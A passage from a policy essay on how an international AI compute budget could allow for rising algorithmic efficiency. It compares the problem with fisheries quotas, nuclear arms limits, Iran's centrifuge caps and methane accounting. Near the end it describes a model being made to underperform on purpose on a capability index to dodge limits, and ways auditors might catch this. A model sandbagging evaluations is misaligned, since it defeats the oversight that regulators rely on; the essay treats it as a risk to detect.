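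Catch quotas also have problems. Crews can throw fish overboard or land them unrecorded. Setting the total requires an estimate of the stock, which scientists often base partly on how much boats catch per day, so creep can distort quotas too. If catches per day hold steady for ten years while catchability rises 3.2% a year, the stock has shrunk by about 27%.

### Launchers and warheads

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an Interim Agreement on offensive missiles, one of the two agreements that came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). It limited launchers, meaning the silos for land-based missiles and the launch tubes on submarines. Satellites could count both, so neither side had to admit inspectors. These are the limits in the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*:

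| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Silos | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine tubes, base level | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Submarine tubes, maximum | 710 | 950 |

Under the SALT I interim agreement, either side could go from its base level of submarine missile tubes to the maximum only by dismantling an equal number of older launchers, so the totals could not rise. The Soviet total was 38% higher than the American one. Aerospace Corporation (2021) describes the agreement as a holding action that essentially froze both forces at existing levels to allow time for further talks. According to the overview *SALT Treaties*, the agreement left bombers, in which the United States was stronger, to the fuller treaty that was supposed to follow.

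The agreement also left out warheads. In 1970 the United States had begun to deploy missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target, called multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs). The agreement allowed both sides to modernise launchers within certain dimensions, as Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* notes, so the United States could put the new missiles into old silos and tubes. By the later 1970s it had 550 Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each and 496 Poseidon missiles on submarines with about ten each. The same 1,046 launchers that could once have attacked one target each could now attack about 6,600 separate targets in total.

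The Nixon administration defended the lower American limit partly by pointing to this technical lead. Many in Congress were not persuaded, and Senator Henry Jackson won a resolution asking that no later treaty set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union.

Jackson's worry looked more justified a few years later. The Soviet Union began to deploy its own MIRVs in the mid-1970s. Its 308 heaviest missiles could carry ten warheads each, enough to hit almost twice as many targets as the 550 Minuteman IIIs. Counting launchers had favored the United States while it alone had MIRVs. Once the Soviet Union caught up, its advantage in the number of silos and the size of its missiles began to matter.

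Negotiators moved towards counting warheads in several steps. The contents page of the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *SALT TWO Joint Draft Text* (1975) lists a separate limit on MIRVs and a protocol for verifying it. The SALT II treaty of 1979 initially allowed each side 2,400 launchers and bombers, of which up to 1,320 could be launchers for missiles with MIRVs or bombers with long-range cruise missiles. If either side had ever tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as having them. The United States never ratified the treaty, though both countries said they would respect its limits.

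The START treaty of 1991 limited each side to 6,000 warheads, but it assigned a fixed number to each type of missile instead of counting the warheads on board. Each Minuteman III counted as three. Negotiators deliberately undercounted bombers without long-range cruise missiles, treating each as one warhead however many bombs it could carry, because slow aircraft seemed less useful for a surprise attack.

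New START, in force from 2011 to February 2026, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and counted the actual number on each missile. The two countries had taken almost forty years to move from counting silos to counting warheads. An inspector would pick a missile at a base, and the hosts would open its nose and show the warheads under covers, so the inspector could count them without learning how they worked. The pandemic stopped these inspections in 2020, and they never resumed.

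### Centrifuges and what they can do

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) also limited machines, but its negotiators planned for better ones.

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3% to 5%, and weapons need about 90%. A centrifuge spins uranium as a gas so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 moves outwards. One machine separates very little, so engineers connect many in groups called cascades.

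Engineers measure the output of a centrifuge in separative work units (SWU). Suppose a plant feeds in N kilograms of natural uranium and gets P kilograms of enriched product and W kilograms of waste. Then:

SWU = P × V(product) + W × V(waste) − N × V(natural)

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

Here x is the fraction of uranium-235 in each stream. The function V gives each kilogram more weight the further x is from one half, so the formula measures how far the plant has separated the two isotopes.

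Making one kilogram of uranium enriched to 3.67%, the limit in the deal, takes 8.2 kilograms of natural uranium and leaves 7.2 kilograms of waste at 0.3%. The values of V are 3.03 for the product, 5.77 for the waste and 4.87 for the natural uranium. Multiplied by their masses, these give 3.03 + 41.55 − 39.92, or about 4.7 SWU. A kilogram at 90% takes about 193 SWU, so a bomb with 25 kilograms of it would take about 4,800 SWU.

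Iran's oldest centrifuge, the IR-1, produces roughly 1 SWU a year, and outside analysts credit the newer IR-6 with several times as much. Starting from natural uranium, 5,060 IR-1s need eleven or twelve months to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. If the IR-6 produces 6 SWU a year, 5,060 of them need about two months. A limit of 5,060 centrifuges of any type would therefore have done very little to slow Iran down.

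For ten years, *Annex I* of the Iran nuclear deal, published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), limited Iran to enriching uranium with at most 5,060 centrifuges, all of them IR-1s, at its Natanz plant. Iran had to put its surplus machines, including the better IR-2ms, into storage monitored by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and it could replace a broken IR-1 only with another IR-1. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives the limit as 6,104 centrifuges because it includes the 1,044 IR-1s that Iran could keep at Fordow, its underground site, where the deal banned uranium enrichment.

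Because the deal fixed the type of machine, a count of machines was also a count of SWU. The annex went further and restricted the development of better types:

- Iran could test only the IR-4, IR-5, IR-6 and IR-8 with uranium for ten years. It could run up to ten IR-4s together but only a single IR-5.
- It could test up to 30 IR-6s and 30 IR-8s only from eight and a half years on.
- It had to mix the enriched and depleted uranium from the IR-6 and IR-8 cascades together again, so that testing produced no stock of enriched uranium.
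- It could go on designing new types on computers, but needed approval from the deal's Joint Commission before it tested a prototype.

The annex also required an agreed procedure for measuring how well the IR-1, IR-2m and IR-4 performed. It limited the product too, as a catch quota does, by letting Iran keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 3.67%. Enriching natural uranium to that level takes nearly three quarters of the work of reaching 90%, so a large stock would have let Iran skip most of that work. By the formula above, 300 kilograms of the gas is only about a quarter of what Iran would need for one 25-kilogram bomb.

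The six powers gained time. Iran got relief from sanctions, kept an enrichment programme, and expected to be free of the limits eventually. The Iran Primer's *The Final Deal* describes a gradual development of the programme after the first eight years, and Iran was to begin phasing out its IR-1s after ten. The limits could not take away Iran's knowledge. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran installed a growing number of advanced centrifuges, and in 2021 it began to enrich uranium to 60%. The tests and computer models that the deal allowed probably helped it do so quickly.

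### Methane and carbon dioxide

Climate agreements cover several gases, so governments that want one total have to convert them all into tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO2). They usually use GWP100, or global warming potential over 100 years, which compares the heat trapped over a century by a tonne of a gas and a tonne of CO2. One tonne of methane counts as 28 tonnes of CO2 in the values governments adopted in 2018 for reporting under the Paris Agreement. The Kyoto Protocol used 21, and a version of GWP100 that includes carbon-cycle feedbacks gives 34.

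Scientists have long known that this number leaves out a difference between the gases. CO2 accumulates, so steady emissions keep adding warming. Methane breaks down in about twelve years, so a cattle herd of constant size soon emits only enough to replace the methane that breaks down, and the warming it causes almost levels off. But a new herd causes a lot of warming in its first decades.

In 2016 a group of climate scientists proposed a measure called GWP*, which follows the temperature more closely by comparing today's emissions with those of twenty years earlier. Cain, Shine and colleagues (2021), in *Comment on ‘Unintentional unfairness when applying new greenhouse gas emissions metrics’*, give the formula for methane:

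CO2-equivalent = 112 × (methane this year) − 105 × (methane 20 years ago)

They use it on three sources that each emit one tonne of methane a year. The first has done so for decades, the second is new, and the third emitted two tonnes a year until it halved its emissions.

| Source | GWP100 (tonnes of CO2 a year) | GWP*, first 20 years | GWP*, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one tonne | 28 | 7 | 7 |
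| New | 28 | 112 | 7 |
| Halved from two tonnes | 28 | −98 | 7 |

GWP* describes the effect on temperature much better. But the polluter who used to emit most now has a negative figure, and the newcomer has the highest. Rogelj and Schleussner (2019), in *Unintentional unfairness when applying new greenhouse gas emissions metrics at country level*, worked out what this would do to countries, using a slightly earlier form of the formula. These are some of their figures for methane in 2015, in tonnes of CO2-equivalent per person:

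| Country | GWP100 | GWP* |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 8.3 | 0.9 |
| Russia | 6.5 | 8.0 |
| Australia | 4.8 | −2.2 |
| Ireland | 3.2 | −2.1 |
| United States | 2.3 | −1.8 |
| Brazil | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| China | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| India | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Under the formula, Australia would have a credit and China's figure would almost double, although Australia emits four times as much methane per person. Rogelj and Schleussner call this "grandfathering", because the formula takes a country's past emissions as its starting point and counts only changes. They argue that it suits wealthy countries with large, stable herds and penalises poor ones whose farming is still growing. If New Zealand halved its methane by 2035, it could claim an extra CO2 budget of two and a half times its annual emissions. High emitters don't always gain, as Russia's case shows, because the formula rewards a country for not increasing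 its emissions, whatever their level.

Changing the formula's starting point changes New Zealand's figure. If the starting point were an equal share of current methane emissions for each person in the world, the formula would count everything New Zealand emits above its share, and its figure would be many times higher than under plain GWP*. If the starting point were zero, the figure would exceed 40 tonnes per person. One country's methane in a single year can therefore count as 0.9 tonnes per person or more than 40, depending on a choice about fairness built into the unit.

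Cain and colleagues think the paper's objection applies to a policy, not to GWP* itself. They argue that a metric should inform decisions, and that governments can use GWP* and still hold New Zealand responsible for its past emissions. They also find the treatment of CO2 and methane inconsistent. A country that stops emitting CO2 doesn't have to undo the warming from its past CO2, so they ask why methane emitters should have to. Anyone who wants to show that New Zealanders emit a lot of methane can report the methane per person.

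Rogelj and Schleussner answered some of these claims in *Reply to Comment on*, in the same issue of the journal. Cain and colleagues are right that GWP* contains no rule about who should cut emissions. Rogelj and Schleussner also have a point, because governments tend to set their targets as net zero in whatever unit they use, and under GWP* that target is far easier for Australia than for China.

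The repair came the next year, when Allen, Peters and colleagues (2022) published their recommendation, *Indicate separate contributions of long-lived and short-lived greenhouse gases in emission targets*. The paper had 33 authors, including Cain, Rogelj and Schleussner. *Consensus Article Calling for Separate Indication of Short and Long-Lived Greenhouse Gases* describes how a small group invited everyone they could find who had recently published on these metrics, and how finding what they all agreed on took much longer than expected. They built on a statement from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that GWP100 overstates the effect of constant methane emissions three- to fourfold and understates the effect of a new methane source four- to fivefold.

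Separate figures have not ended the political disputes. In Ireland, advisers have proposed a national target of "temperature neutrality", under which the country would stop adding to warming but could keep much of its livestock. Duffy, Doedens and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Comment on ‘National temperature neutrality, agricultural methane and climate policy’*, object that Ireland's methane emissions per person in 2050 would still be more than five times those of the rest of the EU. If other countries copied the target, fewer would be left to make the deep cuts it relies on. Duffy and colleagues prefer GWP100 partly because everyone calculates it the same way and its values change slowly. Even an imperfect unit has advantages in a treaty if no country can adjust it to suit itself.

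### What carries over to compute

Limits on equipment get looser as the equipment improves, and this would happen far faster for compute than for fishing. A fishing fleet that improves by 3.2% a year takes about 35 years to triple its catching power. If training methods become three times as efficient every year, a fixed amount of FLOP achieves three times as much after one year. A compute budget in FLOP would therefore be badly out of date before the first inspection report, whereas a fisheries manager can overlook such gains for several seasons before the error matters much.

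The technological leader also gains from such limits, as American missile forces did after 1972, but the gain can be temporary. This matters for any treaty that gives the weaker party more operations to make up for worse methods. Under an equal split of effective compute, for example, Sudria would get twice as many operations as Norland. If it then learned Norland's methods and the ratings stayed the same, it would have twice Norland's effective compute, much as the Soviet Union still had more silos and larger missiles after it acquired MIRVs. Someone in Norland's parliament would probably foresee this, as Senator Jackson did in the United States.

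The methane example is a reason to be careful about baselines. A treaty that froze every nation's chips at their present number, or counted only growth since some year, would in effect set national shares that favoured the United States, even if it never mentioned shares.

The limits on Iran's centrifuges come closest to a chip budget, because a separative work unit (SWU) is a physical measure of what a machine does, and total processing performance (TPP) is a similar rating for chips. Negotiators could name the permitted types of chip, as the Iran deal named the IR-1 centrifuge. Limits on research would be much harder to copy. Iran could design a new centrifuge on a computer, but it had to build and spin one before the design was useful, and inspectors could see that, whereas a new training algorithm is finished when it works on a computer. Iran was also under heavy sanctions when it accepted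 the restrictions, and neither Washington nor Beijing is in that position.

The best fixes from these cases don't work as well for effective compute. Missile negotiators could switch from counting launchers to counting warheads because an inspector can count warheads while a cover hides their design. Fisheries managers could switch from counting days to weighing the catch in port. Nobody can measure effective compute that directly, because algorithmic efficiency is so hard to measure, and an inspector can't check a training method without seeing the method itself. In the methane dispute, critics objected to a formula and its starting point, but anyone could download the emissions data and recalculate every country's figure. With algorithmic efficiency, both the formula and the data would be in dispute, and companies would hold most of the data.

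A quota on finished models would not work like a catch quota either, because a fish can be landed only once, while a company that has trained a model can run as many copies of it as its chips allow.

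## How could a budget allow for rising efficiency?

A cap in plain FLOP gets looser every year as training methods improve. Negotiators could lower the cap on a schedule, restrict the research that loosens it, or give lagging nations the better methods. They could also limit how nations use their compute, or how capable their models may become. The choice should depend on whether inspectors can check the remedy, which nations gain from it, and what it rewards governments and companies for doing.

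### A cap that falls every year

If efficiency triples every year, a FLOP cap that falls by two thirds every year keeps the leader's effective compute constant. Suppose there are two nations, Ardia and Corvia. Ardia has the best methods, and Corvia's are twelve months behind. Each may run 10^27 FLOP in the first year. The table gives effective compute relative to Ardia's first-year methods.

| Year | Operations each nation may run | Ardia's effective compute | Corvia's effective compute | Corvia's effective compute if the cap had stayed at 10^27 |
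|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^27 | 10^27 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 10^27 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 10^27 |
| 3 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 10^27 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^27 |

Corvia has a third of Ardia's effective compute every year, because the cut applies to both and Corvia's lag is constant. Under a fixed cap, Corvia would reach Ardia's first-year level after twelve months, but under a falling cap it never does unless its methods improve faster than Ardia's. That may be acceptable if the treaty is about danger, but if it is about sharing a benefit, Corvia would be giving up its chance to reach a level that Ardia already has.

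Inspectors can check a falling cap just as they would a fixed one, and nobody has to assess individual nations. It is harder to choose how fast the cap should fall. If the schedule assumes that efficiency grows threefold a year and it grows sixfold, Ardia's effective compute quadruples in two years. At the 16-fold median from Scher's study of catch-up, it grows 28-fold. If efficiency only doubles each year, Ardia's effective compute falls by more than half over the same period. A schedule also can't anticipate sudden leaps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone reduced the operations needed 7.2-fold, which would cancel almost two years of cuts to the cap.

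A falling cap also pushes nations to research more efficient methods. A nation that doesn't improve its methods loses two thirds of its effective compute every year, so a government that wanted its laboratories to slow down would put itself at a large disadvantage. A scheduled cut therefore fails one of the five criteria for such rules that Fist, Khan and colleagues set out in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which is to avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious laboratories and countries.

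The treaty organisation could instead tie each cut to the leading country's measured progress, but then Ardia's discoveries would hurt Corvia. Suppose Ardia reports that it has doubled its efficiency, and the organisation halves the cap for both countries. Ardia's effective compute stays the same and Corvia's falls by half. Both governments might prefer that Ardia had not reported the improvement, unless Corvia feared what Ardia would do with it.

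The cuts would free a lot of hardware. By the third year, a nation that once needed all its chips for training would need them only about a ninth of the time. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, warns in *How to pace the US frontier* that compute held back from AI development under an international agreement could produce a very fast surge if the agreement collapsed.

### Two units and a research ban

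The MIRI draft of November 2025 bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, limits unmonitored clusters to 16 chips and restricts research. Before starting a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must hand over its training code, its data and an estimate of the FLOP, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing at the site.

The draft lets a technical body lower the thresholds quickly as methods improve. If delay would create a security risk, the body's director can change them immediately for thirty days. After that, the change needs the consent of an Executive Council. Its first members are the United States and China, each with a veto, and other nations would have to accept whatever the two agreed.

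Scher and colleagues argue that being able to lower the thresholds is not enough, because each threefold gain in efficiency means that inspectors have to watch clusters a third as large, and eventually home computers. Researchers might also find an alternative to today's neural networks that needs far less compute. The draft therefore bans research that advances frontier AI, though Scher and colleagues say they are not enthusiastic about restricting research.

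Such a ban could freeze whatever lead exists on the day it starts. If Ardia's researchers stopped and Corvia could still copy their methods, Corvia would catch up in about a year. If the ban also stopped Corvia from working out Ardia's unpublished methods, the threefold gap would become permanent. Much would depend on who could read the draft's list of approved techniques for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. If every party could read it, Ardia would have to share a secret method or stop using it in those runs. If only inspectors could read it, Ardia would keep its advantage.

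The draft would also let people keep running existing models, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 that were trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by the middle of 2025. GPT-5 took an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or 66 times the limit. A nation that trained at the limit with the same methods would get a model about 0.7 units below GPT-5 on the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, a gap of some fifteen months of recent progress. The countries with the largest models would keep them, and nobody else could train an equal. Open-weight models would reduce this advantage, since anyone can download them. The Executive Council could also limit chip production to replacements and modest growth, which would keep national stocks close to their present proportions.

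It is hard to say whether China would accept this. The AI Futures Project puts America's lead at four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped alone, since much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. A joint freeze could preserve the lead for decades. But it would also stop the lead from growing, so a government that expected to fall further behind might favor it.

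Checking the research ban would be the hardest part. Scher and colleagues suggest interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and using ordinary intelligence work, and point out that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. *The Closing Window* accepts that a government would struggle to recruit top researchers into a secret programme unnoticed. But a state that refuses to open its military data centres may not open its classified research either, and if AI systems learned to do the research, tracking people would achieve much less. An honest nation would then have given up research while a dishonest one continued, and under a fixed FLOP limit the dishonest nation would keep the full benefit of whatever it found.

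### How long physical limits last

*The Closing Window*, by Barnett, one of the four people who wrote the MIRI draft, sorts the ways governments could lose their ability to restrain AI by how easily each loss could be reversed. Governments could persuade a state that refuses inspection to change its mind, but better algorithms are "almost impossible" to reverse, because nobody can make researchers forget a method.

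Under the 16-chip limit on unmonitored clusters, 10^24 operations take about two years. As methods improve, training the same model takes fewer operations, so the limit has to shrink to preserve the two-year delay.

| Efficiency growth per year | Limit after one year (H100s) | Limit after two years (H100s) |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 6-fold | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| 16-fold | 1 | 0.06 |
| 60-fold | 0.3 | 0.004 |

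If efficiency grew threefold a year, inspectors would be looking for people with two chips by the end of the second year, and if it grew 16-fold a year, they would be looking for single chips after the first year.

Scher and colleagues use the threefold figure and expect any tolerable inspection system to last a few years if research continues. *The Closing Window* cites a range from 3 to 60 and concludes that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. An estimate of a few months fits the higher growth rates much better than the lower ones. Both estimates are judgements by people who want a halt, but the arithmetic holds for anyone who expects efficiency to keep rising.

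A budget meant to keep shares fair between large nations is less fragile than one meant to stop every dangerous model. If a country hid a thousand clusters of 16 H100s, that would be a problem, but it would not overturn the division. The country would have 16,000 extra chips, less than a sixth of the 104,000 that each UN member would have received under an equal split at the end of 2025.

If the budget is meant to limit danger, negotiators have to lower the cap in time, because cutting next year's allowance does nothing about a model trained this year. *The Closing Window* notes that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. The weights of the best open models fit into about one terabyte, roughly the size of a laptop's disk, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy of a model is gone.

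### Sharing better methods

The treaty could give Ardia's methods to Corvia instead of adjusting Corvia's share. In the first year of the falling-cap example, Corvia's effective compute would triple from 3.3 × 10^26 to 10^27. Ardia would lose its lead but keep all of its own capability.

Sharing would also increase the danger, because the two nations' combined effective compute would rise from 1.33 × 10^27 to 2 × 10^27. Negotiators could offset the increase by cutting each nation's share to 6.7 × 10^26. This would keep the combined total at 1.33 × 10^27, double Corvia's effective compute and reduce Ardia's by a third. The trade would be plausible if the parties wanted both fairness and a limit on risk, although Ardia would give up both secrets and operations.

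The cut would not affect anyone outside the treaty. Once a method is public, a group with 1,000 unmonitored chips and year-old techniques can do what would have taken 3,000 chips without those techniques. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, point out that the access effect spreads capabilities even if the leaders never share their models. Publication would therefore speed up a spread that was probably going to happen anyway. A delay can still be valuable, for instance if companies use it to repair software that the next model could break into.

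Publishing methods also can't close every gap. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, a laboratory with little compute can become more efficient by inventing better methods faster than its rivals, copying theirs, or training on the output of their models. Publication mostly helps with copying. It doesn't give anyone more chips, and nations with small shares of the budget would gain less from methods that work best in very large runs.

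The AI Futures Project goes further and suggests that an international agreement should make all AI research public. Companies would then have less reason to look for ways to make models more capable, because every competitor would get the results of the experiments they paid for. Publication would also make verification easier and reverse the incentive to hide progress that an effective-compute budget creates. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies should reveal their algorithms more readily under a treaty than if the United States acted alone, though that depends on whether Chinese companies would steal them anyway.

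Inspectors can test whether a published method works by training a small model with it, but it is harder to find out whether a company has withheld a method. The MIRI draft would let inspectors rerun declared workloads, and they could do this using only the published methods. If the result was clearly worse than the original, the company had left something out. However, inspectors could only do small reruns, which might miss a technique that helps mainly at full scale.

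### Correction factors and risk weights

An independent body could also give lagging nations extra operations without knowing exactly how far behind they are. Suppose experts can say only that Norland's methods are between one and four times as efficient as Sudria's. The table shows Norland's effective compute divided by Sudria's under three rules.

| True efficiency ratio | Equal FLOP | Sudria gets 1.5 times as many operations | Sudria gets twice as many operations |
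|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.67 | 2 |

A correction factor of 2, the square root of 1 × 4, minimizes the largest possible inequality. If the true ratio is anywhere between 1 and 4, neither nation has more than twice the other's effective compute, whereas equal FLOP could leave Norland with four times Sudria's. So a correction can help even when the measurement is poor. Norland would notice, however, that if the methods were really equal, it would have half as much effective compute as Sudria because a committee's estimate was wrong.

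The body could fix its factors for several years, as governments do with the weight they give methane. Nations would then gain less by hiding progress from year to year, although they would still hide it before a review. A nation that caught up quickly would keep its extra operations until the next review.

A single factor per nation would also ignore differences between kinds of training. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* compares OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o. A small amount of reasoning training, in which a model learns to work through problems at length, substantially raised o1's scores on hard science and mathematics questions. The same compute spent on more pre-training would have made almost no difference. If a treaty weighted all of a nation's operations equally, nations that moved more of their training into reasoning would gain an advantage.

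In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, published by the World Economic Forum in February 2026, Christoph proposes weighting compute by risk instead of efficiency. A regulator would cap the compute available for high-stakes training runs and issue permits that developers could trade. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards and set a multiplier on the permits it needs for a run. A developer with permits for 10^26 FLOP could run 2 × 10^26 FLOP with a multiplier of 0.5, or 5 × 10^25 FLOP with a multiplier of 2.

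Christoph argues for regulating compute because judgements about capabilities are subjective, whereas cloud companies already meter compute by the GPU-hour. But the multiplier reintroduces subjective judgement. In the example, one of two developers with the same permits may run four times as much as the other because of the evaluators' judgements. A treaty that also used the multiplier to correct for efficiency would have every measurement problem that effective compute has.

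A risk rating would give companies much better incentives than an efficiency rating, which rewards them for hiding what they have discovered. Under a risk rating, a company gains by showing evaluators that it has good security and careful tests. Some of this would be for show, but the companies and the evaluators would at least nominally want the same thing.

Trade would probably move permits towards the leaders. Norland gets twice as much from each operation as Sudria, so it can pay more for a permit, and Sudria would end up with money instead of compute. If the regulator auctioned the permits, Christoph would use the revenue to pay for auditors, evaluation facilities and safety work in countries that lack them. Those countries would not get the models, but they would get a say in how others train them, which may be worth having.

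Christoph's precedent is the EU's carbon market, which started in 2005 with too many permits. The price crashed, regulators later tightened the cap, and covered emissions have since fallen by about 47%. Because efficiency keeps rising, permits in plain FLOP would have to be cut by about two thirds every year to stay equally tight. He admits that the analogy has limits, since compute is not itself a harm and developers might split up their training runs to stay below the threshold.

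### Limiting what compute is for

Dean and Larsen would limit the fraction of compute that companies use for making AI more capable, without limiting the total. A company would log its jobs, convert the hours on different chips into one unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sort the jobs into capabilities work and other work. Capabilities work includes training stronger models, experimenting on algorithms, preparing data, and any internal use of AI that supports these. The company would publish the result, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check it.

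In the illustration, a company with no limit uses 66% of its compute for capabilities work, including 2% for serving customers whose data it later trains on. Another 19% goes to serving other customers, and the rest goes to misuse filters, other research and idle machines. Under the 20% limit, 51% goes to serving customers.

A company with only one type of chip would report the same percentage in chips, GPU-hours or H100-equivalents, but with mixed hardware the percentage depends on the unit. Suppose a company uses 20,000 B300s for research and 80,000 H100s for customers. Research takes 20% of its chips, 38% of its computing power measured by 8-bit speed and 47% measured by TPP. For this reason, Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their conversion ratios.

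A percentage limit leaves relative gaps in compute unchanged. OpenAI, with 1.7 million H100-equivalents, could have used 1.1 million for capabilities work at 66% and 340,000 at 20%. A company with 100,000 would go from 66,000 to 20,000, so OpenAI would have 17 times as much research compute in both cases. If the United States and China both adopted the 20% limit, the roughly fourteenfold gap between their companies' holdings would also remain. A treaty would need an absolute limit to equalise research compute. With a limit of 20,000 H100-equivalents, OpenAI could use about 1% of its chips for capabilities work.

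A percentage cap also rewards growth, since a company can use one more chip for research for every five it buys. A company whose computing power grew 2.6-fold a year, as the world's recently did when measured by 8-bit speed, would regain its old amount of research compute in about fifteen months. If its algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, its effective compute for research would recover in about seven months. The recovery would probably take longer, because a company with less research compute should find fewer improvements. Even so, the percentage would have to keep falling, just like a FLOP cap.

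The AI Futures Project suggests a stricter division for the United States. Companies would use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for capabilities. They would publish the safety research, including most of the code. Auditors then wouldn't have to decide whether an experiment was about safety, because a company that used that compute to improve its models would be sharing the improvement with competitors. Lagging nations would also benefit from the published work. But companies might keep their newest methods out of these experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the safety research less useful.

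So far, auditors have had only limited access to the companies. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive promised in September. One assessor, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to staff only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi adds that even well-intentioned companies have intellectual property to hide.

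These assessors are studying safety, so the pilot does not test compute accounting. A treaty would make the access problem worse, because the people asking for records would come from a rival country. Dean and Larsen's log entries for research jobs include the code and the datasets, which a company would not want a foreign inspector to read.

### Limits triggered by capability

A limit could also depend on what models can do. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes commitments of this kind. If a model has a certain dangerous ability, certain protections must be in place, and the developer delays development or release until they are. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure consumers couldn't easily get it to do so. People who disagree about how soon models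 will have such an ability can still agree on the rule.

Later proposals apply the idea to compute. IFP suggests defining thresholds for automated AI research and giving companies that pass one incentives to move resources into safety work or wider use of existing AI. The AI Futures Project would have the US government measure the best models, including those that companies haven't released, and adjust the required percentages based on the results. It suggests a measure like the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes as a combination of nearly 40 benchmarks.

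Triggers like these account for rising efficiency without anyone having to estimate it, because better algorithms raise a model's score. A treaty could, for example, let each nation run 10^27 FLOP a year until a model reaches an agreed ECI score, and 10^26 a year after that.

The effect on lagging nations depends on whose model triggers the cut. With a worldwide trigger, an American model could reduce China's share to a tenth before China had a comparable model. If each nation had its own trigger, the American share would fall first. China's companies have trailed by about seven months on average, so they would have roughly that long to catch up while China kept its full share. The United States would presumably ask for the worldwide trigger.

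With national triggers, staying just below the score would allow ten times as many operations, so a company would have a strong reason to make its model underperform on the test. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, hiding seven points would delay the cut by about six months. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by training the model further on the tested tasks, to see whether hidden ability appears, and by having AI systems search the company's records for signs of deliberate underperformance. Private tests would also help. An ordinary public index would not be enough, since Epoch AI prioritizes frontier models and has patchier results for smaller ones, which would make the scores of lagging nations the least reliable.

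The AI Futures Project also proposes a rule about which models may help with AI research. Its preferred version would allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. An alternative would cap the ECI score of models used for this research. If every nation followed the nine-month rule, the leader would still have better AI research assistants than the others. Under a fixed cap, that advantage would disappear once the others reached the cap.

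Companies have already tried capability triggers, with discouraging results. Anthropic had promised to stop training if its models passed a certain level and it couldn't be confident they would be safe. In February 2026 it dropped the promise, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. One of its executives said it made little sense to commit alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". A treaty would remove that excuse, but only if each government believed the other's test scores.
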